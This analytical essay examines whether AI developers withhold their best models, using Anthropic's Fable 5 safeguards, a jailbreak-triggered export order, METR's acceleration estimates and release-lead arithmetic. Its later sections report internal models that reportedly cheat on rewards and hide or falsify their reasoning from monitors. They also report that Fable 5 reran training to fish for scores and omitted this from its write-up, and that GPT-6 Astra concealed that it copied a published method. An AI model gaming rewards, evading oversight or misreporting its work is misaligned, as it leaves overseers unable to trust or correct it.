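| What the developer sells | How this protects its lead | Where the protection is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model distilled from the best one | Rivals can use and copy only the weaker model | It may still be good enough to speed up a rival's research |
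| The best model, some months late | The developer has already used it to build something better | A rival that is further behind than the delay still gains |
| An agent for one kind of work | Buyers can't easily turn it to AI research | Coding is valuable both to customers and in AI research |
| The best model, in limited amounts | Large numbers of AI researchers need more compute than the limit allows | Rivals can open many accounts |
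| Finished products and results | Buyers never use the model directly | The developer must know the customer's field |

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers already often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that developers will wait longer before offering their best models through APIs, in order to save scarce compute, avoid distillation and concentrate on higher-margin uses.

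Developers that sell their models will find it hard to please customers without helping competitors. A general model attracts a rival's customers mainly if it is better than the rival's model, and in that case the rival can usually learn from it too. If a developer is six months ahead and sells a model that is five months old, it still has the best product on the market, and competitors gain only a month. If it waits seven months, competitors gain nothing, but customers can buy something better elsewhere. A developer can therefore hold models back for long only if it has a long lead, unless its rivals also hold back or its customers care more about price and reliability than about quality.

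A narrow product can avoid this problem if the customer's work is unlike AI research. An excellent accounting agent may be of little use to someone designing a training run. But according to *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, coding agents were the first product for which a large market would pay much more for better intelligence. Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so a developer can't easily remove a coding agent's ability to do AI research without making it worse at the work customers pay for.

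It is also unclear how much revenue a developer would lose by selling a weaker model. One contributor to the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* gives reasons to think that companies will not want to release their best models. Another point made in the thread is that cheap language models can do much of the work of expensive ones. Rao's account of customers who switch at once suggests otherwise. He also said that a new generation can be about three times cheaper to serve than the last, so selling only old models might tie up *more* chips. A smaller model distilled from the new one avoids this problem, so it is a better choice than an old model for a developer short of compute.

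Whether this middle course counts as withholding depends on which capabilities the public model lacks. Customers who want help with contracts or spreadsheets may hardly notice that a stronger model exists. For AI research, we can compare a developer's staff using the internal model with an equally skilled outside team using the public model and as many chips. If the outside team could work nearly as fast, the developer has in effect released its research-automating AI. If the developer's staff could work several times faster, it is withholding the capability that matters most, even if it sells many other products.

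### Could investors replace customers?

Investors might value automated research so highly that a company could raise money while selling very little. They already pay for far more than current sales. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic's business plan depends on automated research, so its investors are partly paying for work that no customer can use yet.

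But investors have so far backed companies with very fast revenue growth, and that growth is much of their evidence that the technology works. A company that sold little would have to convince them with internal results that it might not want to publish. With less revenue, it would also need far more of their money. Anthropic's commitments are more than six times everything it had raised, and faster research would increase the bill. Investors could probably fund a leading developer through a year of low sales, but they seem much less likely to pay for a decade of data centers for a company that sells little.

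A developer could also earn money without selling access to its models, by trading on financial markets or by selling software and scientific results that its internal models produce. Big Technology expects developers to move toward selling products built with their models for this reason. This weakens the argument from money more than patient investors do, because even a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue may not need to get it from outside use of its strongest system. But it would first have to become good at many unfamiliar businesses.

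Outsiders could use regular reports on compute to check whether developers are shifting it toward internal use. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, developers would log every use of their chips and publish the shares that go to customers and to different kinds of research, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. The proposal was designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a falling customer share could also reveal that a developer is withholding its AI. Dean and Larsen think that the basic method is open to manipulation and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Outsiders could then detect a move of 20 percentage points from customers to research, but might miss a move of five.

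The customer share could also fall for innocent reasons, such as new models being cheaper to serve, and outsiders could not tell from the figures which model customers were using. They would also need to know how long staff had used a system before anyone else could, and how much better it was than the public one. The clearest financial sign of withholding would be a developer capping or ending sales while demand was still strong, with its investors continuing to pay for more compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were instead cutting prices, and each company's revenue grew by almost half.

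## What developers have done so far

So far, developers have tended to use a new model privately for weeks or months before selling access to it, sometimes with certain abilities blocked. None has announced a model that can fully automate AI research, so the evidence on the two predictions comes only from weaker systems.

### Early delays and a ban

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work. Meanwhile, its staff had a much better model than its customers did. GPT-4 could do little AI research by itself, so having it early can't have helped OpenAI much in building the next model, but the same delay would help a developer far more today.

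In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the run-up to GPT-5's launch. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI, which has a similar rule about the output of its own models, replied that testing rivals' systems was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

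Anthropic's motive was competition. It was selling the same model to almost everyone else, so neither danger to the public nor a shortage of chips explains the decision. The case supports the withholding view's claim that developers don't want to speed up their rivals, but Anthropic banned only one customer, which cost it much less than ending sales would have.

Anthropic also sells Claude to at least one rival. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites reporting that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on it. Anthropic's terms forbid only some of what an AI developer might do with a coding agent, and such a large customer gives Anthropic a financial reason not to interpret those terms too strictly.

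### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organizations through Project Glasswing, a program in which vetted partners use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were so much better at finding software vulnerabilities.

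There is good evidence that this danger was real. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. Attackers with the same model could have looked for the same flaws. A small release also needs few chips, which helped Anthropic because it was short of compute, but that shortage wouldn't explain why it chose partners who defend software.

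Whatever Anthropic intended, the restriction also kept the model from outside AI researchers, which can give a developer a competitive advantage. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version by late February, according to a METR chart that Brinton discusses in *If it's not safe for the public*. The public got its first model of this class on June 9, so Anthropic's staff had about three and a half months with a kind of model that no rival could buy.

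### Fable 5 and its limits on AI research

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went only to trusted partners. Anthropic's safety document, *System Card* (2026), describes the underlying model as the most capable the company had trained. Customers could therefore buy a restricted form of Anthropic's best model, which seems inconsistent with the prediction that developers will sell only inferior ones.

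Anthropic had changed its position quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic said in its launch post that the safeguards had since improved enough. Money may have mattered too. According to Goldman, Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO just over a week before the release, although the timing alone can't show that one decision influenced the other.

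Fable's safeguards relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for forbidden subjects. The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. If a customer asked about a blocked topic in biology, for example, a less powerful model answered and the customer saw a notice. At first, Fable itself answered requests for help with frontier AI development, but Anthropic deliberately made its help worse without telling the user.

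This hidden limit applied to tasks such as building the systems that prepare training data, spreading a training run over many chips, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. That share is a poor measure of the effect on rivals. Hardly any of Anthropic's customers build frontier models, so a limit could stop most of the people it was aimed at while affecting very little traffic.

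The policy infuriated AI researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. The system card does list several examples of Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 in their own work, including to investigate a new way to steer a model's behavior.

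Anthropic apologized within about a day and made the limit visible. From then on, an older Opus model answered the blocked requests. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept the refusals, so customers still could not use Fable for the restricted tasks.

Anthropic justified the limit on safety grounds, saying it was worried about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might be as risky as its own but lack comparable safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* suggests that the company was worried about rivals, especially Chinese ones, using Claude to build competing models. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a rule that slows careless competitors also protects Anthropic's lead. But competition was very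 likely part of the reason, because the limit also applied to careful competitors and one heading in the system card refers to "competitive use safeguards".

This is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding help with AI research in particular, but it is quite narrow. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and a rival's engineers could still use Fable for a lot of ordinary programming.

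### The government order against Fable

Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. According to Kahn (2026), the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from providing the models to any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on June 12 and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

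The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team told the White House about the findings. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and put Fable back on sale as soon as possible.

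Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from other developers, could reproduce the exploit. Because Anthropic had just lost its best product, it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so others with the report could repeat the comparison. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable did very little to stop attackers from using this technique.

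The controls ended on June 30, and Fable became available again on July 1. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives about two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives roughly three. A group of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved it on June 26.

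The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to important new models, share information about serious jailbreaks, and set aside compute for government research. The company also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding.

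The government, not Anthropic, widened the release gap for those 18 days. The order concerned foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could apparently keep using the models while no customer could. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected governments to push developers toward release, but in the first big case, government intervention had the opposite effect.

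After Fable returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it until July 7, and after that they needed separate credits. The company seems to have been rationing its best model because it had limited compute, although it may also just have wanted to charge more.

### Model 2

By August, Anthropic was using a better model internally. The company called it "Model 2" in its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of the dangers its systems pose. Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of the company's own tests, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic described the improvement as smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

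Gizchina reports that Model 2 had passed its checks without showing new warning signs, and that Anthropic had not released it because the usual pre-release tests weren't finished. Unfinished testing is a safety reason for keeping a model from the public, but a weak one while employees use it, because Anthropic apparently didn't consider the remaining tests important enough to delay internal research too.

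Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that, for certain kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely from outside use than from internal use. Only a model used inside the company can work on the company's code and on the model's successors. But criminals who want help with a cyberattack are mostly outside the company, so it makes sense to finish testing safeguards against misuse before a release.

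The delay may have been short. On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two forms of its "latest and most capable" model. Taken literally, this means that either the new model was Model 2 under another name or Model 2 was no better. But the phrase may cover only models that Anthropic had announced. Anthropic again reserved the less restricted version for vetted partners, in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut costs for some users, which suggests it was looking for more customers.

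### Astra

OpenAI employees used GPT-6 Astra before its general release around the start of September. On September 5, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that his team had become so much more productive that it brought some of its plans forward by six months.

Sottiaux's post is the most direct statement by anyone at a frontier developer that a release gap helps the company compete. It is also good advertising, because OpenAI had just begun to sell Astra and customers are more likely to want a tool that its makers describe as their secret weapon. The post included no measurements, and launching a product earlier isn't the same as doing AI research faster.

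He also described a benefit of the private period but did not say that OpenAI had prolonged the period to get it. A developer needs time to test a model, build safeguards and prepare enough servers for customers, so its employees would gain a head start even if it released the model as fast as it could. OpenAI had this advantage and gave much of it up by selling Astra, which fits the sales view well.

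Selling Astra gave rivals access to a strong model, but OpenAI's own researchers already had a better one. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It described the model that solved the problem as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and about 10,000 copies had worked on it at once. Liberty concludes that by the time competitors can use one generation, the leading developer may already be using the next.

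### How large the gap has been

The best public measurement of the release gap covers Anthropic from late February to late September 2026. Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's internal and public models to calculate the daily difference between the best internal model and the best public one. The difference averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index.

The index, called the AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. In Epoch's version, a model of ability *C* should score

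1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The method finds the values that best fit all the known results. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, researchers can compare models that took different tests. Five points of ability aren't five percentage points on any one test. They could mean a large improvement on a benchmark near the model's level and almost none on one that is far too easy.

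Points convert only roughly into months. Epoch sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. At that rate of about 1.5 points a month, a 5-point gap would equal a little over three months of progress, if Anthropic's points are the same size as Epoch's. If progress in 2026 was twice as fast, the gap would equal less than two months. The known dates suggest a gap near the upper end of this range, since Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public had Fable 5.

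Brinton's figures imply that, on an average day, Anthropic's employees were ahead of its customers by about as much as Fable 5 was ahead of the best Claude model that remained on sale when Fable was off the market. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the 18 days without Fable. For those days to raise a seven-month average that much, the best public score must have fallen by roughly 5 points. This estimate is very approximate because Brinton's numbers are rounded, and another way of counting gives an average gap of 4.5 points.

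The average has several other weaknesses:

- It starts when a new internal model became available to most staff, which leaves out the weeks before that, when the gap was probably smaller. This makes the average too high.
- Some teams may have used each model before most employees could, which would make the average too low.
- The index measures general ability. Fable's classifiers blocked some AI development work, so the gap for that work was larger than the index suggests, even after Fable went on sale.
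- Seven months at one company can't tell us whether the gap is growing, or how large it is at OpenAI or Google.

Brinton uses the measurement to argue that developers should do internal research only with models they have released. Even people who reject that rule should want better numbers on the release gap. Anthropic publishes three measures of its own progress, but the release gap isn't one of them.

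The same delay will matter more if AI progress accelerates. With time horizons doubling every four months, a model that is three and a half months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If they doubled every two months, it could complete tasks about 3.4 times as long. Patel (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and also expects the delay to get longer. Developers have to build safeguards, train the model for tasks that only customers care about, and deal with lawyers and cloud partners. This work competes with research on the next model.

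Patel's argument is plausible, but the record doesn't yet show longer delays. GPT-4 came out about seven months after its training ended, although that isn't quite the same as the time from general internal use to release. Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5. Developers may be able to automate much of the work Patel describes, as they have with programming, and competition for customers still gives them a strong reason to finish it quickly.

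### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now think their companies should keep the strongest models internal permanently. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. According to the sources, both companies have models far more powerful than anything they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders think the safety problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

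Mills's sources worried mainly that they could not control the models. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking them.

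In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that the company had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the debate is happening, but neither said it had decided to stop releasing its best models. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

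The anonymous accounts are hard to weigh. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and employees who could lose their jobs have good reason not to give their names. But we don't know how many of the sources work at each company, have used the models, or hold the strongest view. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it.

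Mills's story includes some evidence that doesn't depend on its sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results confirm that the companies had very strong models they weren't selling, but not that the models are impossible to control, which is the claim that matters most for whether the public will ever get them.

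So far, developers have mostly delayed releases or blocked some uses for safety reasons. If the employees are right, safety could also lead developers to withhold models permanently. Customers would then lose access even though selling the models would bring in a lot of money and no rival was about to copy them.

### Which prediction fits better

The table separates the motives in each case. A developer can have several at once, and outsiders usually know only the ones it states.

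| Case | Safety | Compute | Competition | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's delay, 2022–23 | Stated reason | Little sign | Little sign | No |
| Ban on OpenAI, August 2025 | Little sign | Little sign | Main reason | No |
| Mythos Preview's limited release, April 2026 | Stated reason, with good evidence | Possible | A benefit, perhaps not a motive | No |
| Fable's limits on AI development, June 2026 | Stated reason | Little sign | Very likely | No |
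| Fable's withdrawal, June 2026 | The government's reason | No | No | Direct cause |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Reported reason: unfinished tests | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Astra's private period, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A benefit, according to the head of Codex | None known |
| Models described to Mills, November 2026 | Reported reason | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

The record up to September 2026 fits the sales view better. OpenAI sold GPT-4 and Astra, and Anthropic put a model of the Mythos class on general sale about three and a half months after most of its staff got access to one. No developer has yet kept a named model internal for very long, although many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected secrecy.

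The looser prediction, that the best systems would be "increasingly reserved" for insiders, has been more accurate. Developers now openly describe models that only their employees can use, and Anthropic has blocked its customers from some of the AI development work that its own staff can do. Competition explains the ban on OpenAI and probably part of Fable's limits, but the companies mostly gave safety reasons for the longest delays. Compute seems to have had more effect on how much customers could use the models than on which models they could buy.

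This is still a fairly easy test of the sales view. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it judged the underlying model to be well below its human engineers at AI research, so it gave up much less by selling the model than it would by selling a true replacement for those engineers. The models that Mills's sources described may be a harder test. If Anthropic or OpenAI never releases them but keeps using them to build newer models, the withholding view will have been right about the outcome, even if most of its supporters expected competition to be the reason.

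## How large an advantage internal use gives

Keeping a model private helps a developer stay ahead only if research goes faster with it than with the best model rivals can buy. Nobody has published a comparison of the two. The closest is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which compares the company's recent progress with its progress when AI did much less of the work. Rivals' researchers use AI too, so Anthropic's advantage from keeping a model to itself is smaller than the speedup METR measured.

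### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and most of its members concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. The team put in about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, and METR took no payment. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

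The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison included models that Anthropic never released.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for METR's assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

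When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the scores hard to compare. The 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's models, so it doesn't measure how fast its rivals alone were improving.

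Taking newer, unreleased models into account raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research labor Tadepalli uses, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who saw only public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. The unreleased models make this much harder to believe.

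Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

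Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help rivals. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than the index alone because its team saw much more than it could publish. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that even people inside Anthropic interpret differently.

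### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but it thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

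Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50%. He objects that METR ruled out extra compute for training but not for *experiments*. Suppose AI makes every researcher *k* times as productive, and Anthropic therefore buys *k* times as much compute to test their extra ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, progress is then *k*^0.55 × *k*^0.45 = *k* times as fast, with 45% of the credit going to compute. If the two together caused the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, AI itself accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%. The interviews give this some support, since one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

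This calculation assumes that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic had to pay more for some of its compute in the third quarter, and a company will buy less compute as prices rise. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises very steeply, by about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

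Anthropic's spending offers a rough check on the objection. The old pace of progress already depended on fast growth in compute, so only growth *above* the old trend can help explain a speedup. You's estimate of the company's compute spending in 2023 is $433 million, and the estimates for 2025 add up to about $6.8 billion, so spending grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about $32 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The actual figure was close to $40 billion a year, or about 25% above the trend.

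Tadepalli's argument implies that research compute would have to be double its trend to double progress. Research would then have needed about 96% of Anthropic's compute, up from 60% in 2025, leaving almost nothing for customers who paid $17 billion that quarter. A rise to 72% is much more plausible. It would put research compute 50% above trend, which explains about a quarter of a doubling under Greenblatt's formula. This check is approximate because it treats spending as a measure of compute and assumes that research kept a constant share of it before 2025. Still, it suggests that compute explains a meaningful part of the faster progress, but less than Tadepalli claims.

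The objection also affects how much of its advantage a developer gives up by selling its model. A rival that buys the model can make its researchers twice as productive, but if it can't also double its compute for experiments, it progresses only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). The developer therefore gives up less of its advantage by selling to a rival that is short of chips than to one that has plenty.

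### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Better models come from better software and more training compute. Suppose only software progress speeds up. To double the overall rate of progress, it must become three times as fast if software used to supply half of the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if software used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

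If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, speeding up software progress two- to threefold through labor alone requires the square of that, a four- to ninefold increase in labor. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates about a tenfold increase, with a lot of uncertainty.

Tadepalli's objection would reduce this number considerably. If compute for experiments grew in proportion to labor, a two- to threefold increase in both would be enough to double overall progress at the start. So a doubling could mean that AI makes researchers about three times as fast or about ten times as fast, depending mostly on how many extra chips they received.

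Staff surveys can't settle the question. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's number, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat smaller. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

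### What the agents do all day

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展* (龙), a Chinese financial news report, gives these figures from OpenAI's September post. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. By November, the top figure was as high as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

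If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times as much research labor as its people alone provided. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress 2.2 times as fast. But the agents did little of the work that is hardest to replace. Their output grew most in writing code for research and infrastructure, followed by technical help and review, and then by starting, monitoring and debugging runs. Only a small part of their output involved choosing what to work on or whether to continue a project.

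In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures like these because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

The dollar figures also suggest an advantage that doesn't depend on secrecy. An outside lab whose researchers used the same models as much would pay OpenAI's prices, while OpenAI's only costs are running the chips and any sales it gives up by using them internally. A developer could therefore sell its best model to the public and still use it far more heavily than its rivals could.

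Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This share can't be converted into a speedup. By Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast if the AI-led work took no time and the rest went no faster, but AI also helps with work that people lead, and it leads some projects that people would never have started. Anthropic's models did the rating, and they could have overstated Claude's share.

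Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from these data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of the year. This is a lot to conclude from six months of data. Developers probably hand over the easiest work first, and progress could slow sharply when only the hardest tasks are left.

### A test of original research

Epoch AI found in October that public models were still poor at discovering new research methods by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of data. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent paper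 by human researchers that neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for this and excluded gains that broke the task's rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5 didn't improve on the baseline at all. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some of these runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up and Sol left them out entirely, so people had to check everything the models reported.

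Newer models did not fully succeed either, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that implementing the idea was hard, as well as coming up with it.

The test is a limited measure of AI research in general. It used a single problem, and Epoch AI chose a method it already knew had worked, even though most human ideas also fail. Anthropic's models do far better when the goal is precise. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

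InnovationEval is consistent with METR's estimate, because people can choose the ideas and still work much faster when agents do the rest. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". At this stage, a rival with plenty of agents but few good researchers would gain much less from buying the leader's model than one might expect from the rival's spending on AI.

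### What a lead is worth in months

Suppose two developers start level, and one withholds a model that lets it work at twice the old pace while the other works at 1.4 times that pace. After 12 months, the leader has made the equivalent of 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 16.8, a gap of 7.2 months. The 1.4 is only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies has measured the pace of any single rival.

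Suppose the leader releases its model after six months and the follower also immediately reaches twice the old pace. The follower makes 8.4 months of progress in the first half of the year and 12 in the second, or 20.4 in total. The lead is now 3.6 months, half of what it would have been without the release.

The release stops the lead from growing but does not shrink it, because both companies then move at the same speed. In calendar time, the lead is only 1.8 months, since the follower now works at twice the old pace and can make 3.6 months of old-pace progress in that time. If the leader withholds the model for another six months, it gains 3.6 months of old-pace progress, which it could have made itself in less than two months, and gives up half a year of revenue from its best model.

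The leader will probably have built something better by the time it releases the first model. The table includes cases in which a new internal model triples the leader's pace after six months.

| What the leader does | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its model and stays at twice the old pace | 24 | 16.8 | 7.2 |
| Releases it after six months and stays at twice the old pace | 24 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
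| Keeps it and reaches three times the old pace after six months | 30 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Releases it after six months but keeps a better one that triples the old pace | 30 | 20.4 | 9.6 |

In the last case, the leader's advantage keeps growing even though it sells a very strong model. Liberty describes this as a race between how fast a private lead compounds and how fast it spreads to others. The release gap would stay the same length in months, but each new internal model would make that gap more valuable.

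The example probably exaggerates how much a release helps the follower. People take time to learn to use a new model well, and rivals with little compute can't run as many agents or test as many ideas. Epoch AI similarly argues that a shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese developers to run experiments. But the example also leaves out copying. A follower that distills the released model might be able to run its own version more cheaply than it could buy access.

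### When faster research keeps speeding up

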